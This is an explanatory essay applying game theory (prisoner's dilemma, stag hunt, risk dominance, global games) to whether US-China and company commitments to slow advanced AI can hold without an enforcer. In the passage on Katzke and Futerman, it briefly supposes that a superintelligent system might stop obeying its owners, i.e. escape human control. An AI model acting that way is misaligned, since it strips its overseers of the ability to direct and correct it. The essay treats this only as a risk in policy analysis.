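# Equilibrium selection and stability of international commitments on advanced AI

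## What does it take for a commitment on AI to hold without an enforcer?

International commitments on advanced AI are public promises by states or AI companies about how they will develop the technology, such as promises to go more slowly or to warn others when something goes wrong. Whether or not these commitments are legally binding, no authority above the states can force states to keep them. Economists and political scientists have studied such promises for decades in arms control, fisheries and pollution, largely using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

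Suppose two governments have each promised to slow work on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Both fear what a race may bring, but each knows that the other could continue in secret or withdraw openly, and that no higher authority would stop it. Roughly, each will keep its promise if doing so serves it better than breaking it, given what it expects the other to do. Most of the difficulty lies in those expectations.

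Commitments on AI take several forms. A declaration is a joint statement of aims, usually without numbers. A threshold fixes a level of computing power or measured capability at which some duty begins. An incident channel lets governments warn each other about dangerous behaviour by an AI system. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes one that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up after their September 2026 summit, alongside a dialogue on "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. A company safety policy is a firm's published rule about what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Pauses have also been proposed. Under Plan A, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 with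 AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

### Four games

In game theory, a game consists of players, their choices, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. Payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes by how much the player wants them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a game in which two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or to pause. Each state's preferences come from self-interest, mainly in its survival, prosperity and position among other states.

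In the table below, government A picks a row, government B picks a column, and each cell lists A's payoff first. A government gets T when it races alone, C when both restrain, P when both race, and S when it restrains alone.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | C, C | S, T |
| **A races** | T, S | P, P |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which neither government gains by changing its own choice alone. Which of the table's four cells are equilibria depends only on how C compares with T and how P compares with S. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if C is at least as large as T, and mutual racing is one if P is at least as large as S. If T is at least as large as C and S is at least as large as P, there are two lopsided equilibria, in each of which one side races and the other holds back.

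**Prisoner's dilemma.** Let T, C, P and S be 5, 3, 1 and 0. If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. So A races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both get 1 when they could have had 3. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. More talk doesn't help, because both sides already understand the situation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes this point and adds that a conditional commitment would solve the problem. Suppose A could bind itself to restrain if and only if B does. B would then get 3 by restraining and only 1 by racing, so it would restrain. But A must actually be bound, because once it has seen B restrain, it would still rather race and get 5.

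**Stag hunt.** Now let the four payoffs be 3, 4, 2 and 0. The game is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A does best to match B, restraining if B restrains (4 against 3) and racing if B races (2 against 0). There are two equilibria in which each government makes a definite choice, mutual restraint with 4 each and mutual racing with 2 each. Both governments prefer mutual restraint.

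**Chicken** is the prisoner's dilemma with the values of S and P swapped, so that racing together is the worst outcome for both governments (T is 5, C is 3, S is 1 and P is 0). A government that expects its rival to race would now rather restrain. The two pure-strategy equilibria are the outcomes in which one government races and the other restrains. Each wants to be the one that races, so each has a reason to appear committed to racing. In a third equilibrium, each government chooses at random and restrains one time in three, so both race four times in nine.

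**Agreement on whose terms?** In the last game, both governments want a deal, but A prefers a cap on the computing power used in training and B prefers a cap on what the finished model can do. Each government gets 4 from agreement on its preferred terms, 3 from agreement on the other's terms, and 2 if they fail to agree. Both deals are equilibria, since a government that abandons either one alone loses at least 1. There is also an equilibrium in which each government independently insists on its own terms two times in three, and they then fail to agree five times in nine. The planned incident channel may resemble this game. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist interviewed by VOA, said that the two governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Any threshold might be better for both than none, but still suit one of them more than the other.

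In the remaining case, C exceeds T and S exceeds P, so restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, and nobody needs a commitment. This possibility makes the historical record harder to interpret. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign. The economist Barrett suggests in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that countries may sign only what they would have been happy to do anyway, so a commitment that everyone keeps may not have changed anyone's behavior.

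Barrett also objects to the two-player table itself. He regards it as a gross error to assume that every game of the prisoner's-dilemma type has only two countries as players, and sees a large difference between two players and three. His earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), found in two separate models that agreements do little to improve on countries acting alone when many share the resource. The two-player simplification is more defensible for AI than for the atmosphere, at least for now. *The Closing Window* (2026) takes the United States and China to be both the main developers and the dominant powers, so that a bargain between them, with each bringing in its allies, could plausibly support a wider regime. That stops being true if development spreads to more countries.

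### Why states have to enforce their own agreements

In the prisoner's dilemma above, an outside enforcer would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. If a court fined any government that raced, and the fine was worth more than 2 units of payoff, racing would bring less than 3 against a restrained rival and less than 0 against a racing one. Private contracts work somewhat like this. Treaties don't, because participation is voluntary in two senses, as Barrett puts it. No state has to negotiate, sign or ratify a treaty, and there may be nobody who can force a state that has ratified one to comply.

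Without an enforcer, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it as long as the others do. When many countries are involved, the usual test also considers those outside the agreement. As the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, defines it for environmental agreements, no signatory wants to withdraw and no outsider wants to join.

According to Barrett, no institution has the power to make a state obey. The International Court of Justice issues judgments that are legally binding on the parties, but it can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. States can accept it in advance, and over 300 treaties contain a clause to that effect.

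Treaty law also allows states to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980), a party may withdraw under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. Once the withdrawal takes effect, the duty to perform ends. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, it removed an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms their remaining obligations. A government that joined an AI treaty because it expected rapid progress would have trouble arguing that such progress was unforeseen.

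The Convention's article on breach comes closest to enforcement. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, any other party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes the position of all. That condition seems to fit an arrangement where each party holds back because the rest do. The injured side may therefore legally respond to racing by racing itself, but it gets no other help.

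Arms control treaties have usually included a clause that lets states withdraw. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council (Nielsen and Simpson 2004). The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar clause with six months' notice. The American Society of International Law's *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* concludes that the wording appears to let each party judge for itself whether the condition is met. President Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, though the two sides had agreed that the treaty would be of "unlimited duration" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*). North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in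 2003, which the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI counts as the first use of such a clause in a modern multilateral arms control agreement.

Self-enforcing agreements can still include punishment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed draft agreement for a halt, provides for diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then stronger measures to disrupt dangerous projects. But the parties themselves have to carry these out and bear the burden, and they must be willing to do so when a violation occurs. The draft also identifies two ways it might fail: some countries may never join, and some that do may back covert projects. Barrett treats these as the problems of participation and compliance and argues that they should be considered together, because a state that can leave without consequences can always escape a penalty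 for cheating by leaving.

An outside enforcer might have drawbacks even if states could create one. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites studies of private contracts in which coercive sanctions may crowd out the parties' own willingness to perform, and explores whether the same could happen between states. For AI the question is mostly theoretical, since nobody is offering to be the enforcer.

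### Companies

AI companies do have an authority above them. A legislature can require restraint, a regulator can fine them, and a court can hold them to a contract. But a published safety policy is usually neither a statute nor a contract, and a company can rewrite it about as easily as a state can give notice under a treaty. The law may still apply, for instance if a firm misleads customers or shareholders about what it does. Investors, who pay for the next round of training, can also press managers to drop a restraint that reduces revenue, or to keep it if they fear an accident more.

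A binding contract would solve the prisoner's dilemma between rival AI developers, but antitrust law, which prohibits collusion between competitors, may make that contract illegal. In the United States or the European Union, rival companies that agree to delay their products risk a charge of collusion even if their motive is safety, unless a government requires or exempts the arrangement. Governments can agree with each other to slow down without breaking any such rule.

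A partial workaround is for each company to make its own conditional promise. Dafoe and colleagues observe that a set of separate conditional commitments can serve the same purpose as a joint one. Their example is a compact among American states, in which each state promises to give its presidential electors to the winner of the national vote once enough other states have promised the same. It is unclear whether competition authorities would accept parallel pledges like these from rival AI firms.

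Government promises about AI also depend on companies, which often do the work that governments have promised to slow or report. Triolo told VOA that before an incident channel could function, both governments would need domestic systems that require their major AI companies to report serious incidents.

### Reaching an agreement and keeping it

An agreement can fail because the parties never reach it or because it later falls apart. Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium the players reach when a game has several. An outcome is stable if it survives the temptation to defect, errors and changes in the technology.

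In a stag hunt, mutual restraint can be a Nash equilibrium that the governments never reach. Suppose both are racing and each gets 2, though both know they would each get 4 if they both slowed down. A government that slows down alone gets 0, so if each doubts the other enough, both keep racing. Mutual restraint would hold once reached, because a government that abandoned it would get 3 instead of 4. But they could keep racing indefinitely, even with full knowledge of each other's payoffs and no ill will.

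*Agreements Have a Clock* finds this pattern in its model of Plan A: a country that restrains alone exposes itself to the other's progress, both gain if both restrain, and mutual racing is also an equilibrium. The gain from restraint depends on the paper's assumptions about payoffs, in particular that a joint pause lowers the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development while each country keeps its share of strategic control. A government confident of winning the race would dispute the assumption about strategic control, and if its payoff from racing while the other restrains (T) were high enough, it would be playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analysts disagree about which of the two games the AI race resembles.

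In a stag hunt, an agreement can fail even after the players have reached the good outcome, which here is mutual restraint with a payoff of 4 each. If a technical advance raises the payoff to racing alone from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement is no longer self-enforcing in a single play, even though nobody has cheated. A false report can also end the agreement while the payoffs stay the same. If one government is wrongly told that the other has started racing, it expects 2 from racing and 0 from restraint, so it races. The other government sees this and races too, ending an agreement that both wanted.

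A payoff table also leaves out time. *Agreements Have a Clock* concludes that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. The parties may also change. *The Closing Window* warns that open conflict between the United States and China could rule out even basic diplomacy and could push both to develop more advanced AI in search of an edge, even if leaders on both sides had come to see AI as a threat to human existence.

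Two governments stuck racing in a stag hunt each need a reason to believe that the other will stop racing too. That reassurance does not help when a government already trusts its rival to hold back and expects a payoff of 5 from racing alone. Such a government will hold back only if it expects racing to bring it a loss later.

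## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Advocates of racing generally assume that a government gains more from racing alone (T) than from joint restraint (C). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) summarizes their argument before criticizing it. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of thinking, could let whoever controls it overpower everyone else, so a state should want to get it first and fear a rival doing so. On this view, T, C, P and S might be 4, 3, 2 and 0, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

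The usual reply is that AGI might also ruin the country that builds it. The risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone lowers the payoff to racing alone (T), and if T falls below the payoff to mutual restraint (C), the race becomes a stag hunt. Whether T falls that far depends on how much better winning is than losing, how much shared damage racing is likely to do, and how far apart the rivals are.

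### Raising the cost of catastrophe

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organization RAND, presents the argument as a simple model. Two identical countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and if only one accelerates, that country is more likely to succeed. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

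Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the country that develops it first and 2 to the other, and that a country racing alone has a 75% chance of getting there first. Before counting the catastrophe, the lone racer expects 8 (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2) and its rival expects 4. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of being first and expects 6.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 4 − c, 8 − c |
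| **A races** | 8 − c, 4 − c | 6 − c, 6 − c |

When c is 1, T is 7 and C is 6, so each country races whatever the other does. When c is 3, T falls to 5 while C stays at 6, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. The switch comes at c = 2, or in general at c = (½ − x)(V − v), where V and v are the values of coming first and second and x is the chance that a restrained country still beats a racing one. One can read c as the probability of a catastrophe times the damage, so a 10% chance of losing 30 units gives a c of 3.

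Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large c becomes, because once B is racing, A incurs c either way and gets 2 more from racing than from restraint. This cancellation is central to Tan's (2025) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two players deciding when to deploy AGI when the winner takes nearly everything. Since a catastrophe would hit a player whether it deployed or waited, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when players deploy. A worse catastrophe only widens the range of conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

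Tan attributes the difference from Abraham and colleagues to timing. They describe governments choosing before a race starts, while Tan describes a race already under way. This timing affects what an accident would change. Tan expects that even a serious AI disaster would not stop the race if it left the winner's prize intact. Abraham and colleagues think the United States and China would have a reason to cooperate if they shared a belief that the risks exceed the first mover's advantage. Both can be right, because a disaster that raises c makes restraint a possible equilibrium without moving governments out of the racing equilibrium.

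But the cancellation assumes that the danger stays the same if one government stops racing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. Suppose the danger lowers each government's payoff by 1 with one racer and by 4 with two. Then T is 7, C is 6, S is 3 and P is 2, and the game is chicken. Writers on AI races rarely consider this case, though its assumption seems at least as plausible as a fixed danger.

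Abraham and colleagues also model a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with c at 1 and a 10% chance of AGI arriving each round, suppose countries fix their pace at the start. Mutual restraint then becomes an equilibrium once the slower pace earns about 0.11 more per round than racing while the other country holds back. If faster development earns more before AGI arrives, as most investors seem to expect, these returns favor racing instead.

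### The distance between rivals

The two countries in the RAND model are equally capable. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, introduced unequal rivals, and later papers treat it as the first formal model of an AI race. According to Abraham and colleagues, it examines how research capability, enmity between teams and uncertain information affect the precautions that teams take, and so the chance of disaster. As *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes the underlying trade-off, each competitor divides its resources between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster.

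In the 2016 model, knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, presumably because a team that can see a close competitor has more reason to skimp on safety. Having more competitors also seems to increase the risk. Abraham and colleagues object that the model leaves out the incentives behind the teams' investment decisions. The model also assumes that the harm from a catastrophe never exceeds the value of winning, and this assumption matters a good deal.

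*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops that limit. In its game between two states, four variables determine the payoffs: the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, the winner's advantage (W), the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence (written here as k), and technological uncertainty (σ). W runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The harm k is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. In the formulas, σ governs how reliably the more capable state wins.

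A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% risk, written r below, that its system causes a catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses and still wins runs no such risk. Let p be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The appendix derives two thresholds for k. Above the lower one, a state will pause if its rival pauses:

k = (W / r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))(1 − p) − 1

Above the other, it will pause even if its rival races:

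k = ((1 − r)W / r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)(1 − p) − 1

In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) between evenly matched rivals with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86, and the payoffs at three levels of k are as follows.

| Cost of catastrophe (k) | T | C | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
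| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Restraint is better whatever the rival does |

If k were capped at 1, as it is in the 2016 model, evenly matched rivals in this setting could only be in a prisoner's dilemma. The game can be a stag hunt only if a catastrophe is at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe might be human extinction would readily accept that it is at least that bad.

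Unlike in the RAND model, a state pauses even against a racing rival if k is large enough. Pausing preserves some chance that the state wins safely, which makes the catastrophe less likely. The shared cost therefore no longer cancels when the state compares pausing with racing.

A lower winner's advantage favors restraint. When W is 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.81 and 5.91. More uncertainty also favors restraint, because cutting corners then does less to raise the chance of winning. When σ is 0.2, racing against a pausing rival raises that chance only to 68%, and the thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16.

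When k is 2, evenly matched rivals are in a stag hunt. The game changes if one state has a lead large enough to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does, because it would still win 62% of the time against a racing laggard, and win safely. The laggard races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The paper calls this world "Subversion". It suggests that a large American lead could make the United States more willing to pause but China less willing, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a lead first and negotiate afterwards.

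The other three worlds are "Safe Harmony", in which both states pause; "Trust", which is the stag hunt; and "Preemption", in which mutual racing is the only stable outcome. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but also covers other games. For example, with the same lead and k at 1, the frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races regardless, so the frontrunner races too.

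The exact figure of 15% is hard to defend. The paper bases it on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 in which between 38% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Those researchers were judging AI in general, not the extra risk from racing. But the result is less sensitive to this number than one might expect. Cutting the risk to 5% raises the lower threshold for evenly matched rivals only from 1.59 to 2.93, because in this model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

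The payoff from mutual restraint is more doubtful. The model assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins safely, so each expects 0.5. That is closer to a careful race than to a moratorium. If a pause meant that nobody got superintelligence, and a government valued that outcome at only 0.2 on the same scale, k would have to exceed about 4 before the government preferred joint restraint to racing alone.

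The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Readers can check the algebra themselves, so the affiliation matters mostly for judgments like the 15% and for the paper's claim that governments are coming to fear AI more.

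### If firms are the players

Both models treat a country as one decision-maker that directs its companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models the companies instead. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

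They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI below a critical market size, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

On this point the paper is closer to Tan than to the RAND report. Abraham and colleagues find that joint restraint becomes an equilibrium when the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds what a country gains by racing alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe an industry in which the prospect of a bad outcome alone doesn't stop anyone. Part of the difference comes from the number of players. If one of two countries holds back, only one project remains, but if one of ten firms does, nine continue. Two governments could therefore be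 in a stag hunt while the companies under them keep racing, unless the governments can control those companies.

Individual promises look more useful in the model of competing firms than in a prisoner's dilemma with two choices. Firms can adjust their speed gradually, and if one credibly commits to investing more in safety, its competitors should respond by slowing down. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. With few competitors, extra resources may make development safer because firms have enough for both speed and safety, so a cap on computing power could increase the risk.

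### What is winning worth?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing using the same assumptions that are used to justify it. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about their own survival. If so, they argue, racing brings three dangers.

The first is war. A decisive advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack data centers and chip factories before the project was complete, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Keeping the project secret would help little, because a rival that successfully spied on it could keep up, and one that failed to would have more reason to attack.

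The second is loss of control. A system able to overwhelm every army would be a mortal threat to its owner if it stopped obeying. Katzke and Futerman add that such a decisive lead probably requires the AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways to control the system.

The third danger is to the winner's own political system. The few people controlling a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory might then destroy liberal democracy in the United States, even though defending it was a reason to race.

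Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 2 for T, 10 for C, 1 for P and 0 for S, if the column player's payoff comes first in their table. They also claim that both countries would prefer to abstain if any of the three disasters had a non-negligible probability. But a non-negligible probability is not enough by itself. Under the RAND inequality, the expected loss has to exceed what a country gains by racing alone, and a decisive military advantage is an enormous gain.

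The argument has another gap. The dangers of racing can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt only if they harm a state that races alone, not just states that race each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whose case against racing overlaps with this one, first lower P, the payoff when both states race, from 2 to 1 to reflect the risks of a race. The result is still a prisoner's dilemma.

A state that races alone does face the threat of a preventive attack. But much of the pressure to neglect safety comes from having a competitor close behind, so a state whose rival has stopped could take more care. The concentration of power is also an odd deterrent, since the leaders who decide whether to race may be the ones who gain that power.

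Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the case for racing differently, arguing that winning may not be decisive. A state with very advanced AI could perhaps dominate one with today's systems, but not necessarily one whose AI is a few steps behind. It would need a long lead, which is hard to keep. Competitors can train their systems on the outputs of the leader's. State-backed hackers can probably steal the models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, while stopping the best-resourced state attackers takes level five. A country that feared defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers.

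One objection is that AI systems that improve AI could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that this rapid growth would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that loses control of its AI has not won anything. They admit that none of these considerations is conclusive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower T from 4 to 3, which leaves T, C, P and S at 3, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but a weak one. A government certain of its rival's restraint is indifferent between racing and holding back, and with any doubt it does better to race. They say that only the order of their numbers matters, but that order includes the tie between T and C, which puts the game on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. They do note that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen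 the case for restraint.

The two critiques are in tension. If AI advantages are modest and brief, rivals have less reason to start a war over them, and the rapid improvement that Katzke and Futerman fear becomes less likely. The prisoner's dilemma is most plausible in an intermediate case that neither critique handles well, where AI brings a large and lasting advantage that falls short of domination, and racing carries a real but moderate risk.

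### What leaders believe

Governments act on the payoffs they perceive. In the table for evenly matched rivals, a government that puts the loss from catastrophe at 1 sees a prisoner's dilemma, and one that puts it at 4 sees a stag hunt. If the two rivals differ in this way, the first races whatever the second does. The second, knowing this, races too, because its payoff is −0.18 if it races and −0.31 if it holds back. One government that doubts the danger is therefore enough to rule out mutual restraint, even if the danger is real.

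The RAND model excludes this case by assuming that both countries see the same risks and benefits, an assumption Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. They argue that cooperation requires common knowledge of the danger, so that each side knows the other sees it too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that leaders' estimates are rising. It cites a March 2023 open letter, with more than 30,000 signatures, calling for a six-month pause; the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that November; and the international network of AI safety institutes agreed in Seoul in May 2024. These are signs of concern, but most of them required little of governments, and none shows that a leader ranks joint restraint above racing alone. The White House titled its July 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*. The paper also concedes that countries are not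 single decision-makers, since an American administration facing an election every four years may favor short-term decisions that run against the country's long-term interest.

Whether a country races also depends on what it believes about its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and anyone could download many frontier models. A country that started racing because it thought its rival already was could persuade the rival to start.

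A government that accepts that superintelligence is dangerous may still decide to build it. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it develops superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will develop it if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. If it cares above all about its own survival, it would develop superintelligence.

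## When racing and restraint are both stable, which one do players reach?

If an AI race is dangerous enough to be a stag hunt, two governments can settle into either mutual restraint or mutual racing, and neither will want to switch alone. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of choosing between such equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than the other equilibria do. It is risk-dominant if it is the better bet for a player who is very unsure what the other will do. Mutual restraint is always payoff-dominant in a stag hunt, but either outcome can be risk-dominant.

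Let T, C, P and S be 3, 4, 2 and 0 again, and let p be the probability that the rival restrains. A government that restrains expects 4p. One that races expects 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better only if the rival is at least two-thirds likely to restrain. With even odds, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so racing is risk-dominant. In general, the bar is

p = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (C − T)]

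Here P − S is what a government loses by showing restraint when its rival races, and C − T is what it loses by racing when its rival shows restraint.

If S rises to 1.5, the bar falls from two-thirds to one-third, and restraint becomes risk-dominant. The equilibrium payoffs are still 4 and 2, because neither government receives S in either equilibrium. Reducing the loss from being cheated can therefore change which outcome the governments reach without making a successful agreement more valuable.

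The models in the previous section differ widely on how confident a government would have to be.

| Payoffs | T | C | P | S | Chance of rival restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt above | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Abraham and colleagues, c = 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, k = 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 79% |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, k = 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.31 | 31% |
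| Katzke and Futerman | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, mutual restraint between evenly matched rivals becomes an equilibrium when k reaches 1.59, but risk-dominant only at about 2.9. In the RAND example, the corresponding values of c are 2 and 4. Between the two thresholds in either case, two governments could agree that racing is too dangerous and still have good reason to race. Restraint looks easy under Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers.

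When the players differ, Harsanyi and Selten multiply the players' losses from deviating alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the original stag hunt, the product is 1 × 1 = 1 for mutual restraint and 2 × 2 = 4 for mutual racing. Suppose only one government gets protection that raises its S to 1.8. The product for racing falls to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so restraint becomes risk-dominant. The other government would still lose as much as before by restraining alone, but it has more reason to expect its rival to restrain.

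*Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) proposes insurance of this kind for internet routing. Networks would all gain from a more secure way of routing traffic, but a network that adopts it alone pays for it and gets no extra security. An outside insurer could cover that loss. Rival governments have no obvious insurer, though each could insure itself by keeping chips and staff ready to resume work. But the same reserve would help a government that wanted to cheat. If the reserve raises S and T equally, it does nothing to make restraint risk-dominant, and once T exceeds C, mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

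Harsanyi and Selten thought rational players would choose the payoff-dominant outcome in a stag hunt. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and adopted risk dominance instead.

### Slightly different information

Risk dominance assumes that each player is very unsure what its rival will do, but two governments that understood the game perfectly might agree to restrain. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, by Carlsson and van Damme (1993), explains how a tiny amount of private information can prevent this. In a global game, the payoffs are uncertain and each player gets its own slightly inaccurate estimate of them.

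Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through the original example, which involves two investors. The same game can be applied to two governments that each choose between racing and restraint. Racing always yields a payoff of 0. Restraint yields θ if the rival also restrains and θ − 1 if the rival races. If both governments know θ exactly, each restrains whatever its rival does when θ is above 1, and each races whatever its rival does when θ is below 0. When θ is between 0 and 1, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.

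Now suppose each government sees θ with a small random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A government with an estimate below 0 races. A government with an estimate barely above 0 thinks there is almost an even chance that its rival's estimate is below 0 and that the rival will therefore race. By restraining, it would gain almost nothing if the rival restrained and lose almost 1 if the rival raced, so it races too. With errors of this size, the risk that the rival will race is enough to make a government race at any estimate up to about 0.15.

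A government with an estimate just above 0.15 has to worry that its rival's estimate is just below 0.15 and that the rival will race. It therefore races too, which raises the limit below which governments race to 0.25, then to 0.31, and toward 0.5. The same reasoning works downward from 1, where governments restrain whatever they expect their rival to do, and it also approaches 0.5. The only strategy left is to restrain if one's estimate is above 0.5 and race if it is below.

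At one-half, a government thinks its rival is equally likely to restrain or race, and is indifferent between the two. Restraint also becomes risk-dominant at this point. The result holds however small the errors are. If θ is 0.3 and the errors are tiny, both governments can be certain that mutual restraint would benefit them, but they race anyway. Levin (2006) explains in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty* that they lack common knowledge. Each may know that restraint is worthwhile, and even know that the other knows it, but at some later step in this chain they are no longer certain.

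Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this argument. It requires some chance, however remote, that restraint is worthless or that it is best whatever the rival does. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extend the result to any number of players and choices, but find that the selected outcome may then depend on fine details of the errors. *Common belief foundations of global games* reviews the more basic objection that people who need to coordinate usually generate public information as they do so. If everyone sees the same informative signal, they may be able to coordinate on it, and there can again be several equilibria.

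Governments racing to build AI see much of the same information, such as published test results and new models. Public information influences them beyond its content, because each government also learns what the others have seen. A joint scientific report on AI risk might therefore do more to coordinate two governments on restraint than separate secret briefings that reach the same conclusion. But a report that both governments read as reassuring could just as easily coordinate them on racing.

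### Temptation and fear

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) applies global games to two armed groups that choose in each period between peace and attack. Let C be the value of lasting peace, T the payoff to a surprise attack, P the payoff when both attack at once and S the payoff to a group caught by surprise. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last whenever C is at least as large as T. S doesn't matter in this case, because neither group expects an attack.

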